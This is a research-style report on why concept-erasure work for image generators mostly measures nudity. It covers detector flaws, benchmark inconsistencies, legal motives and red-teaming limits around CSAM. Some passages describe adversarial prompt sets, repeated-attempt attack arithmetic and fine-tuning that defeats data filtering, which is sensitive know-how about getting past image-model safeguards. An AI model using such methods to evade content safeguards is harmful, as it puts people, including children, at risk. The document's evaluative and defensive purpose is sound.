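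NudeNet also has a classifier, which assigns a single label to a whole picture, and its training data included child sexual abuse images. Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025) reported the discovery that October. According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, the dataset held more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Nearly 680 were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors, and more than 120 showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew. The real number may be higher, because the centre did not look for abuse images it had never seen before.

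Anyone could download the dataset from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, from June 2019 until the centre asked for its removal. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. It reviewed 50 of them in more detail and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model, which did not require having the images. But researchers who test for nudity partly to keep sexual abuse imagery out of AI models have been relying on a tool whose training data included such imagery.

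NudeNet remains popular partly because it is free and has few rivals. In notAI-tech's current *NudeNet* documentation, its developer calls it the best open-source nudity detector. The developer now has little time for the project and is looking for someone to take over.

### A tool for finding offensive images

*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced Q16 to help people document large image collections. Q16 is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for dataset creators, which asks whether any of the data "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

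Q16 adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Schramowski and colleagues tuned it on pictures that 2,716 people had rated from immoral to moral. They treated pictures with an average rating below 2.5 out of 5 as inappropriate and those above 3.5 as acceptable. Q16 learned a numerical description of each group from these examples, and it classifies a new picture by which description fits better. It correctly classified 96.3% of the rated pictures that were not used in training.

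That figure leaves out pictures with middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Schramowski and colleagues also warn that Q16 may mostly reflect the raters' moral views.

Q16 flagged 40,501 pictures, or 3%, of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures of objects and animals that researchers have used for years. The flagged pictures included swastikas, Ku Klux Klan uniforms, a murder scene and abused women. An earlier search by hand had missed some of these. Q16 also flagged hundreds of pictures of gas masks, ticks and spiders.

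Those false alarms did little harm when Q16 was used as intended. Schramowski and colleagues deliberately made it over-inclusive because they expected a person to review the images it flagged, and they advised against deleting those images without review. When researchers use Q16 to score an image generator, usually nobody checks the flagged images, so a picture of a spider could count as a safety failure.

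### Seven categories and two detectors

Schramowski and Kersting also helped to create I2P and published it, with two colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the paper that introduced their steering method. They took their definition of "inappropriate" from the questionnaire used for Q16 and noted that OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E reflected a similar idea. Their categories were hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that judgments about such images differ between cultures.

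The team entered 26 search terms into Lexica, a site that stored pictures made with Stable Diffusion and the prompts behind them. It collected the prompts from up to 250 top results for each term and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. The sexual content category had four search terms, including "nudity", while the hate category had only one, "hate".

Lexica returned pictures that resembled the search term, regardless of the words in their prompts. Many I2P prompts therefore look harmless, and an automatic checker rated only 1.5% of them as toxic. This makes I2P a good test of whether a model produces disturbing pictures that nobody explicitly asked for. But a category label only records which search found the prompt, so a prompt labelled "violence" may well produce a picture with no violence.

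The team generated ten images for each prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They used NudeNet because Q16 was bad at recognising explicit nudity, having been tuned on pictures that contained almost none. Nudity was therefore the only kind of content in I2P with its own detector. The other six categories shared Q16, which doesn't indicate whether it flagged an image because of blood, a swastika or a spider.

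The combined detectors flagged 52% of the images Stable Diffusion generated from "shocking" prompts and 35% of those from "sexual" ones, so nudity was not its worst problem on this measure. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports that the strongest version of its method cut the rate for all prompts from 39% to 9%, and it considers most of the remaining 9% false alarms. A better method would therefore have had little room to improve the score. A NudeNet count, however, can fall almost to zero, which makes it more attractive to anyone who wants to show progress.

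The published dataset also lists, for each prompt, the percentage of its test images in which NudeNet detected explicit nudity. Researchers can sort by that column to find prompts that reliably produce nudity. The dataset has no such column for violence, only the label from the original search and Q16's general classification.

### How the other categories dropped out

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, was probably the decisive step. The paper dealt mainly with sexually explicit pictures and copyrighted artistic styles. The researchers generated one image for each of the 4,703 prompts, including those for hate and self-harm, and ran NudeNet on the results. The unmodified model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and Erased Stable Diffusion produced 134.

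They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, which produced 417. This comparison may help explain why they counted nudity, since Stability AI's filter had targeted only adult content and testing for violence would have revealed little about how well it worked. If so, Stability AI's worry about sexual images of children indirectly influenced what researchers measured, even though they were testing for nudity in general.

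Gandikota and colleagues did cover the other categories in an appendix, which gives scores for all seven using Q16 and NudeNet together. Suppressing nudity barely reduced the rate for the violence prompts, for instance. They also trained a version of their model to suppress a long list of harms, including hate, suicide and cruelty. So researchers already had the prompts and tools for a broader, if crude, test in 2023.

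The paper's main text reports only the body-part count, and later papers, such as *ActErase* by Sun and colleagues, mostly copied this practice. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) opens with the risk of "Not-Safe-For-Work" and copyrighted material, but its main experiments cover only artistic style and nudity.

The field's mathematics also applies to concepts other than nudity. *TEA* defines successful suppression for any concept, given a function that returns 1 if an image shows the concept and 0 if it does not. The risk that a model produces the concept is then the average of that function over many images. The formula works equally well for violence or harassment, but someone has to supply the function, and for nudity researchers can download an approximate one. *TEA* illustrates its method with a prompt for a topless woman in a garden, replacing her with a woman in a summer dress.

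### Sets made only of nudity prompts

Adversarial testing led to more specialised sets of prompts. Four of the most common are Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion, P4D and UnlearnDiff. Ring-A-Bell also tested violence, but suppression papers mostly use its nudity prompts.

For UnlearnDiff, researchers selected 142 I2P prompts that tend to produce nudity, about 3% of the original collection. Papers that use only this subset leave out the prompts for hate, self-harm and I2P's other categories.

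The prompt sets differ greatly in size. In the nudity tests Xiang and colleagues ran for *VisualErase*, the published percentages imply 95 prompts for Ring-A-Bell and 1,000 for MMA-Diffusion. For P4D and UnlearnDiff, the older methods' scores fit a total of 142 prompts, but those of the unmodified model and *VisualErase* fit only 118. If these totals are right, some scores in the same column come from different sets of prompts, and small differences between them mean little.

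### What counts as nudity?

Even papers that use the same detector, NudeNet, count different body parts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitals. Gandikota and colleagues counted all nine exposed body parts that NudeNet could recognise at the time, including armpits, bellies and feet. Xiang and colleagues counted four: genitals, the anus, buttocks and women's breasts.

| Does it count as nudity? | *Safe Latent Diffusion* | Gandikota and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
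|---|---|---|---|
| Genitals | yes | yes | yes |
| A woman's bare breasts | no | yes | yes |
| Bare buttocks | no | yes | yes |
| A man's bare chest | no | yes | no |
| Bare feet, belly or armpits | no | yes | no |

A picture of a family at the beach could therefore add to the nudity count in one paper and not in another. The longest list is hard to defend as a measure of explicit content because it includes bare feet, which few people would call explicit. This may matter less for comparisons within a paper, which applies the same list to every model, but a method could still improve its score by generating more people with shoes on.

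The detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and researchers must choose the threshold above which a detection counts. Xiang and colleagues use 0.45 when they score images with NudeNet alone, while others use 0.6. A lower threshold catches more real nudity but also causes more false alarms. No value is obviously correct, but researchers can make their results look better by choosing a high one.

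The NudeNet detector has also changed. The early version had six classes of body part, version 2 had 16, and the current one has 18 and comes in two sizes. A paper that says only that it used "NudeNet" leaves out information that other researchers need to reproduce its count.

These choices may explain why published baselines differ. Gandikota and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both ran the I2P prompts through a version of Stable Diffusion. The first team's baseline was 796 images with exposed body parts, while the second's was 665 exposed body parts, and one image can show several. Readers can compare models within either paper, but not the 134 in one with the 6 in the other.

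Researchers have known about the detector's mistakes since at least 2023, when Gandikota and colleagues noted that NudeNet often reported male genitals in images that had none. When they checked these images by hand, they found that their method had removed male genitals completely.

### The same models with two different scores

Xiang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much the scoring matters. They scored ten models for nudity with NudeNet alone, then with a stricter test that counts only recognisable explicit anatomy and excludes underwear, suggestive poses and heavily blurred bodies.

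The stricter test combines NudeNet with LlavaGuard, an AI model that can answer questions about whether an image is safe. LlavaGuard assesses whether any of the listed body parts is visibly recognisable and whether the picture as a whole shows nudity. It has no information about which model made the picture. Both answers must lean clearly towards yes. In addition, either the answer about body parts must be an especially strong yes, or NudeNet must detect a listed part with a confidence of at least 0.70.

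The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to nudity under each test. UCE and STEREO are two earlier suppression methods.

| Model | Ordinary prompts, NudeNet alone | Ordinary prompts, stricter test | UnlearnDiff, NudeNet alone | UnlearnDiff, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 94.1% | 35.6% | 100% | 39.8% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 21.2% | 2.5% | 76.1% | 5.6% |
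| UCE | 24.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 7.7% |
| STEREO | 3.4% | 0% | 25.4% | 0% |
| *VisualErase* | 1.7% | 0% | 30.5% | 0% |

Erased Stable Diffusion fails on about three quarters of the UnlearnDiff prompts according to NudeNet, but on about one in 18 according to the stricter test. A company deciding whether the method was good enough to use might reach opposite conclusions depending on which figure it used.

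Many of NudeNet's detections were plainly wrong. Xiang and colleagues show it flagging armour, puppets, clothed people and vague textures that resembled skin. Whether it was also wrong to flag men's bare torsos depends on the definition of nudity, because NudeNet's own list of body parts includes them but the stricter test does not.

The stricter test also has weaknesses. Xiang and colleagues set its thresholds using 83 labeled images. On those images it raised no false alarms, but it missed 4 of the 19 that showed explicit nudity. They preferred missing some nudity to counting harmless pictures, which is reasonable for a research comparison but less so for a company that wants to keep explicit images away from children. With only 19 explicit images, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower. The test may also do worse on new images, because Xiang and colleagues chose the thresholds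 to suit these ones.

The explicit images that the test misses probably explain only a small part of the gap between its figure and NudeNet's. If the test misses about a fifth of explicit images, the true rate for the unmodified model on ordinary prompts would be about 45% rather than 35.6%, still less than half of NudeNet's figure.

A more serious concern is that the researchers introduced the new test together with the method that does best on it. When *VisualErase* suppresses nudity, it sometimes adds clothes and sometimes a censor-style blur. The stricter test counts the blur as a success, while NudeNet often flags it as nudity. On the UnlearnDiff prompts, three older methods, including STEREO, score better than *VisualErase* under NudeNet, but *VisualErase* matches the best of them under the stricter test. The new definition seems sensible, since a body that nobody can make out is not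 explicit, but it would be more convincing if other researchers had chosen it.

*VisualErase* does far better than the other methods on the probe that bypasses the text prompt, whichever measure is used. NudeNet finds nudity in 19.5% of cases with *VisualErase* and in at least 73.7% with every other method.

Detectors for other concepts make similar mistakes. When Xiang and colleagues tried to suppress Taylor Swift's likeness, a face-recognition program counted eight images from three kinds of attack as failures, but the researchers judged that none of the eight looked like her. They did not publish a score for the tench, a kind of fish, because the classifier reacted so often to other fish and to fishing scenes. Nudity is easier to measure than most harms, but NudeNet's errors are large enough to change which method looks best.

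### Do broader benchmarks help?

Researchers have tried to replace this patchwork with more systematic benchmarks. UnlearnCanvas, from 2024, covers 60 artistic styles and 20 types of object. It is good for testing whether removing one style from a model damages others, but it contains no harmful content.

Six-CD, also from 2024, covers nudity, other harmful content, celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and artistic styles. It scores nudity separately from other harms, so good results on nudity can't obscure poor results on violence. The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, or HUB, covers 33 concepts in four groups: celebrities, styles, intellectual property and unsafe content. Only three of the concepts, including violence, are in the unsafe content group.

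These benchmarks have had little visible effect on the seven recent papers in the count above. One of the seven tests the same numbers of styles and objects as UnlearnCanvas, so it probably uses that benchmark. None of the seven measures violence, so none can have used the parts of Six-CD or HUB that do.

One reason may be that the I2P nudity count takes less work to run. It needs only 4,703 images and a free detector, while HUB has 16,000 prompts for each concept, or 528,000 in total. Researchers can also compare their results with several years of published I2P scores, although many of those comparisons are unreliable because studies use different thresholds, detector versions and lists of body parts.

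## Did the law cause the concentration, or is nudity easier to measure?

Nudity carries some legal risk, because a model that can draw naked adults may also produce illegal images of children or real people. Researchers can also measure it with a free, ready-made detector. Either reason would lead them to test for nudity, so the test's popularity can't show which mattered more. The reasons given in the founding papers, the other targets researchers chose, and the order of events are better evidence. Together they suggest that a lawsuit helped make artistic style a target, but that the law affected the choice of nudity only indirectly. The detector and an early precedent probably mattered more.

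### The reasons the founding papers give

Five papers from November 2022 to August 2023 shaped how researchers in the field test their work. None of their introductions cites a law on sexual images.

The earliest, *Safe Latent Diffusion*, warns that models trained on unfiltered web data pick up human biases and may reinforce them. It steers its model away from 20 terms. One is "child abuse", listed between "weapons" and "brutality", but nothing in the list reflects the special legal status of sexual images of children.

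When Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion in 2023, they called both pornography and copyrighted content "undesirable". They criticized existing safeguards on practical grounds, because users could easily switch off Stable Diffusion's output filter and retraining on filtered data had taken 150,000 hours of processor time. They cited a lawsuit only in connection with artists.

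Two papers from March 2023 treat nudity as a side issue or leave it out. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari et al., 2023) argues that every creator should have the right to "opt out" of a model at any time. It describes its 16 tasks as removing particular characters or objects (such as R2D2 and Grumpy Cat), artistic styles, and memorised training images. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang et al., 2023) mentions "regulation" among several public concerns but names no particular rule. Its benchmark covers identities, objects and styles, and it presents the removal of NSFW content as an extra use of the method.

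The last of the five, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), also cites the artists' lawsuit. For offensive images, it cites a February 2023 press article whose headline calls easily made AI pornography a nightmare for women. The stated concern was therefore harm to women, two years before Congress made it a crime to publish such forgeries.

These researchers cited a lawsuit when they discussed style, so their silence about the law on nudity is some evidence that it didn't motivate them. But introductions to computer science papers are short, and a team that worried about criminal law might still have left it out.

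### Style, objects and nudity compared

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and other companies in a federal court in California. The following month Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in Delaware over the use of its pictures in training. After these suits, the legal risk of imitating a style was no longer hypothetical, but it remained uncertain because copyright protects particular works rather than a general style.

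*Safe Latent Diffusion*, which came out before the lawsuits, did not test artistic style, but all four later papers did. Gandikota and colleagues removed the styles of five modern artists or series, including McKernan's, and *Unified Concept Editing* uses McKernan's name as its worked example. The link to the lawsuit is nearly explicit, although the researchers say they chose the five because of reports that Stable Diffusion imitated them. Artists had complained about imitation before anyone sued, so those complaints may have prompted both the lawsuit and the research.

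No ready-made detector existed for style, so Erased Stable Diffusion relied on human ratings. Thirteen participants looked at five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same person. Genuine works averaged only 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as real works by a similar artist (3.16), and pictures from the model with the style erased averaged 1.12. The paper used this method even though it was slow and rather uncertain. It could have measured violence the same way, so difficulty of measurement can't fully explain why it didn't.

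Objects are the opposite case, because nobody risks a lawsuit or prosecution over a generic picture of a parachute, but ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, can recognise one. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten kinds of object in turn and generated 500 pictures of each. Removing "parachute" cut the share that ResNet-50 recognised from 98% to 23.8%, while removing "church" cut it only from 73.8% to 54.2%. *Unified Concept Editing* repeated the test with the same ten harmless objects, although it suggested that the technique could help to remove "harmful symbols". In November 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* still used ResNet-50 to check for churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench.

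The table compares the main targets as they stood in 2023.

| Target | Legal risk in the United States | Ready-made detector | Common target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | indirect, through its closeness to illegal images | NudeNet | yes |
| Artistic style | copyright lawsuits | none at first | yes |
| Celebrities | claims over the use of a person's likeness | face recognition | yes |
| Churches, parachutes | none | ResNet-50 | yes |
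| Violence | little | only Q16, which gives no reason for its verdict | rarely |
| Hate | little | only Q16 | rarely |

Every common target, unlike violence and hate, carried some legal risk or had a good detector, and nudity had both. This pattern is consistent with either factor being enough to attract researchers, but it is based on only six categories and could have other explanations.

### How hard is it to score violence or hate?

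Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement that researchers chose what to test based on what they could measure, in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Most of the methods they examined had originally been tested only on nudity, so they added violence and horror. They left out hate and extremism, which they say depend heavily on context and "often lack distinctive visual signatures". A prompt about discrimination, for instance, may produce an ordinary picture of a person.

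Violence is easier to see, but the common detectors were poor at finding it. Chen and colleagues had three people label each of 8,015 generated images, then compared their labels with those of several classifiers. One classifier based on CLIP was right about violence 91% of the time but detected only 35% of the violent images. Its accuracy was high because only 11% of the images were violent, so labeling every image non-violent would have been right 89% of the time. Another classifier, made specifically for unsafe images, detected only 16% of the horror images.

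NudeNet was not especially accurate either, agreeing with the human labels on nudity about 82% of the time. Its advantages were that it was free, familiar and specific to nudity.

Researchers can also use a detector as part of the removal method. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) calls nudity "highly abstract" and therefore hard to remove, but it uses a public NSFW detector as a training signal, rewarding the model whenever the detector rates a picture as safer. This approach requires a program that recognises the harm, so the availability of nudity detectors may attract researchers to nudity even when they consider it a difficult target.

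Automated scoring also spares researchers from looking at the pictures. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) says its team kept manual inspection to a minimum and relied mainly on automated filtering and numerical scores. An earlier team that examined web images by hand reported nausea and headaches.

Newer AI models that answer questions about images are making measurement less of an obstacle. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, one such model matched human judgments about horror 89% of the time. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests all six of I2P's non-sexual categories and scores them with both such a model and Q16. If measurement has been the main obstacle, tests for violence should become common over the next few years. If they don't, precedent would be a better explanation.

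Researchers may also prefer tests that their methods can pass. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that every method tested struggled with violence and illegal activity, so a team that left out those categories would report better results. There is no direct evidence that anyone chose tests for this reason.

### Models that sexualise women unprompted

Researchers may also have noticed nudity simply because image models kept producing it. It was already visible in the training data by 2021. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) searched LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B with about 414 million captioned images, for ordinary words such as "aunty", "Nigerian" and "Latina". They got pictures from pornographic websites, including some of rape.

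They then searched the captions, in case the search software had skewed the results. Of 37,769 entries with "Latina" in the caption, 28% also had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. For "desi", a term for South Asian people and culture, the figure was 34%. The word list also included "hot" and "adult", so some of these entries probably weren't sexual. But LAION had estimated that under 1% of the images in the whole dataset were NSFW, and false matches probably don't explain all of the difference.

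*Safe Latent Diffusion* then tested whether this bias carried over to Stable Diffusion. Its team prompted the model with phrases such as "japanese body" for 50 countries, generated 100 images for each, and used NudeNet to detect exposed genitals. NudeNet found them in 35% of images on average, but in over 75% for Japan. The training data showed a similar pattern. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries. The word "body" makes nudity more likely, so the test exaggerates how often it appears unprompted, but that can't explain the differences between countries.

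The team's steering method cut the figure for Japan to 12% and the average to about 9%. The countries with the most nudity before steering still tended to have the most afterwards.

Other studies asked models directly for images of women. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) put the probability of an NSFW result from Stable Diffusion at 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that prompts describing supposedly undesirable features, such as frizzy hair, sometimes produced sexualised pictures even in models marketed as trained only on safe images.

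The way training images are selected may make this worse. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model further on pictures that a program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, had rated as attractive. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of that program, suggests that a filter favouring pictures of women could increase sexualised output, but leaves this for future research to test.

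All this gave researchers a reason to care about nudity that had nothing to do with prosecution. The influence is documented in one case, since *Safe Latent Diffusion* says it was extending the work of Birhane and colleagues. But that reason doesn't explain why later papers dropped the other harms. When Chen and colleagues had people label pictures made from the I2P prompts, 20.7% showed horror, 15.5% nudity and 10.1% violence. Nudity was more common than violence, but not by enough to justify ignoring violence.

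### What the order of events rules out

NudeNet dates from 2019, and I2P and Stable Diffusion 2.0 both came out in November 2022. The Stanford team didn't report abuse images in LAION-5B until December 2023, and the new laws on AI-generated intimate images followed in 2025 and 2026. These later events can't have started the focus on nudity, although they may have helped sustain it.

The older criminal laws came early enough to have caused the concentration, because CSAM had been illegal for decades. Researchers were also raising concerns about illegal images by October 2021, when Birhane and colleagues warned that web-scale datasets contain images of sexual abuse and asked whether a model might memorise and reproduce them. They also cited European data-protection and copyright law, but in relation to privacy and ownership rather than nudity.

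If criminal law influenced the benchmarks, it most plausibly did so through Stability AI's filter for adult content, since Gandikota and colleagues compared their method with the filtered model. But this explanation rests on two inferences, that the law motivated Mostaque and that his filter led the researchers to count nudity.

The law didn't force anyone to look only at nudity. OpenAI filtered violence as well under the same American law, and the German team behind I2P listed seven harms. German law does restrict some hateful and violent images, but the team cited a dataset questionnaire and OpenAI's content policy rather than the criminal code. None of the five founding papers mentions payment firms or app stores in its introduction.

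### Legal reasons in recent papers

Some recent papers give legal reasons, but mostly in general terms. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) says that removing sexual content or celebrities' faces helps a model meet "ethical and legal standards". *Concept Acupuncturist* calls its method "compliance- and safety-oriented". *DyME* (2025) is the most explicit, aiming to reduce "legal and policy risk in real deployments", but it deals with copyrighted characters. *TEA*, which does concern nudity, cites harm reduction as its motive.

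The new laws on intimate images are more visible in research on nudification. *BODYBENCH* (2026) cites the Take It Down Act and reports on the Grok episode. It evaluates ways of altering a photograph so that an AI model can't easily undress the person in it, but it doesn't test concept suppression.

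## Is adult nudity a sound stand-in for what the law forbids?

Suppression papers deal with adult nudity, most of which is lawful, while the harshest laws concern children and people who did not consent. Adult nudity is therefore a stand-in that researchers can test in place of subjects they can't. They can learn something about CSAM this way, because a model that can't depict sex can't depict child sexual abuse either, but they learn much less about intimate images made without consent.

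### Why researchers don't test for CSAM directly

Directly testing a safeguard against CSAM would mean asking the protected model for CSAM and counting the failures, and in the United States each failure could make the tester a criminal. The federal CSAM statute has no exception for research. Its defence for people who promptly destroy or report what they have covers at most two images, while the I2P benchmark alone has 4,703 prompts. The Seventh Circuit's ruling in the Anderegg case is little help because it protects keeping obscene virtual images at home, not making them in a laboratory.

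Some of the resulting images might be protected speech, as Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, but a tester can't know in advance whether a model's output will be protected.

This legal risk may have pushed researchers towards adult nudity, the closest lawful subject. It can't explain why they neglect violence, since an American researcher can legally generate as much gore as a test requires.

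Companies can still test parts of the problem. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a paper by the industry group Tech Coalition, says red teaming, or structured attempts to make a system fail, may test whether a system can generate, transform, describe or facilitate harmful content, or whether it fails to block such content. Some of these checks don't require an illegal picture. For instance, a company can see whether its system refuses a request before any image exists. It can also check separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict sex, and treat a model that does both as risky. But these checks don't show how often the whole system would produce CSAM.

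### Should testers have a legal exemption?

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would protect testers from prosecution if they met certain conditions. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn says testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while the people they are trying to stop accept no such limits. Without a safe harbour, a company that wants a safer model takes a legal risk by testing it for faults.

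Some states have already acted. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM, for example, has an exception for adversarial testing. But a state can't exempt anyone from federal law, so an Arkansas company that relied on the exception could still face federal charges.

Pfefferkorn repeated the proposal in an opinion article after the Grok episode. According to a summary by Newser, the article compares AI testers to cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department did not protect until 2022, after major Russian hacks. That protection was a policy about whom to prosecute, which a later administration could withdraw, so a statute would be more secure.

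Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but expresses doubt that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. This is a fair objection to treating the law as the main cause of the Grok episode. Most of the pictures seem to have shown adults in revealing clothes, and xAI could have tested for those lawfully, using photographs of consenting staff. A safe harbour would remove an obstacle for companies that want to test, but it wouldn't make unwilling companies test.

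An exemption that anyone could claim could also be misused, because a person caught with abuse images might say they were testing a model. Testing can also harm the testers, who would probably need to look at some images even if software did most of the scoring. Content moderators and police officers who see abuse images often suffer as a result.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes instead that AI companies promise not to punish researchers who test their systems in good faith. Such tests often break a company's terms of service, which generally forbid attempts to produce harmful content even when the content is legal. The promise would help someone testing for violence or adult nudity, but a company can't guarantee that a researcher won't be prosecuted.

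### Britain's testing defence

The UK has passed roughly the law Pfefferkorn wants, although it doesn't protect testers until ministers make the necessary regulations. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, concedes that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they try to test whether an AI model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. As a result, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail.

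The bill already included a power to authorise testing for CSAM. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) explains that ministers were extending this power to extreme pornography, intimate images and other kinds of child abuse content, such as advice on grooming. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology firms and child-safety charities would be able to test models before release.

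Parliament has since passed the bill as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a minister write regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and create fines for testers who break the rules. Section 112 lists the offences the defence could cover, including making or possessing indecent images of children and creating fake intimate images of adults.

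Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before anyone can rely on them. Even then, the defence will permit testing without requiring it, and it can't protect a company from prosecution in the United States.

Because the minister must authorise each tester, an offender couldn't simply claim to be one. But a small university team with a new method would also need the minister's permission, which the government may be slow to grant.

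The Act's offence of making, possessing or supplying a CSAM generator had not taken effect by August 2026, but researchers may need the defence more once it does. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and "will not criminalise AI developers". But a researcher would have to possess one of those optimised models to study it.

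### A child wearing glasses

Without such permission, researchers need a good stand-in. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used one in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* to test whether removing children from training data would stop a model from producing CSAM. Stability AI had removed adult content instead. Child-safety groups recommend keeping children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and many companies have pledged to follow their recommendations, but nobody had measured whether excluding children works.

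The team chose to filter out children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted anyone under 18 as a child, whether in a photograph or a painting, even if only part of the body was visible.

The researchers could not legally or ethically test for CSAM, so they tested whether the filtered models could produce a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, such an image combines a child with another element. Glasses, like nudity, can also make a person harder to recognise and change how old they look. The pictures are harmless, so the researchers could generate hundreds and pay people to judge them.

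The first difficulty was identifying the images that contained children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, AI models that answer questions about pictures, and searches of captions for words such as "toddler". The best method combined image and caption. It found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. Because it missed about 6% of the pictures with children, a developer using it to filter a dataset of billions of images would leave millions of them in.

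The team then trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. CC3M has about 2.3 million general pictures, and LAION-Face has about 34 million pictures with human faces. Filtering removed about 27% of each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. The LAION-Face figure is higher partly because the dataset is larger and partly because the affordable detector found only 87% of the children there.

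### How many tries does it take?

Creţu and colleagues describe the test as a security game, an idea from cryptography, between a model's developer and an attacker trying to misuse the model. An attacker with access to the model's weights may first alter them. The attacker then chooses a prompt and starting noise, generates a picture and checks it. The attacker wins if the picture has the properties they wanted, which could include a particular age or a particular child's face as well as the forbidden content.

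An attacker who fails can try again, so a low chance of success on each attempt may offer little protection. If the chance of success with one picture is r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n, where (1 − r)^n is the chance that every attempt fails.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a figure invented for illustration. An attacker then has a 65% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts, and more than 95% after 29. If a better safeguard cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%, which would take about four hours at five seconds a picture.

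Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a minimum time that an attack must take, such as 20 years. At five seconds a picture, the attacker could make about 126 million attempts in that time, so each attempt's chance of success, r, would have to be below about one in 42 million. No practical test could confirm a rate that low by counting failures.

The same arithmetic makes perfect nudity scores less reassuring. A method that blocks nudity on all 142 prompts in UnlearnDiff could still have a true failure rate of about 2%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts and reuses the prompts that work best might need fewer.

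### What the filter achieved

Filtering made children with glasses only slightly harder to generate. With prompts that the researchers wrote, the filtered CC3M model needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed 9. An automated search for better prompts reduced the numbers to 9 and 7. A 95% chance within 12 attempts implies that more than one in five pictures succeeded, even though the filter had removed nearly 94% of the children.

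The filter changed the children's apparent age more clearly. In pictures that raters thought showed a child with glasses, the child's average apparent age rose from about 7 to about 15 in both datasets. A picture counted as a success even if a rater was only "slightly confident" that it showed a child with glasses, so some successes may have shown people who could pass for young adults. The law still protects 15-year-olds, but the number of attempts alone makes the filter look less effective than it was, especially for young children.

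The filter did little to stop anyone who could train the model further. After a little extra training, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, although the children in their images still looked two or three years older.

The team also tested the effect of a perfect filter. They used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. Perfect filtering might therefore protect a model that its developer hosts and nobody else can train, but Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

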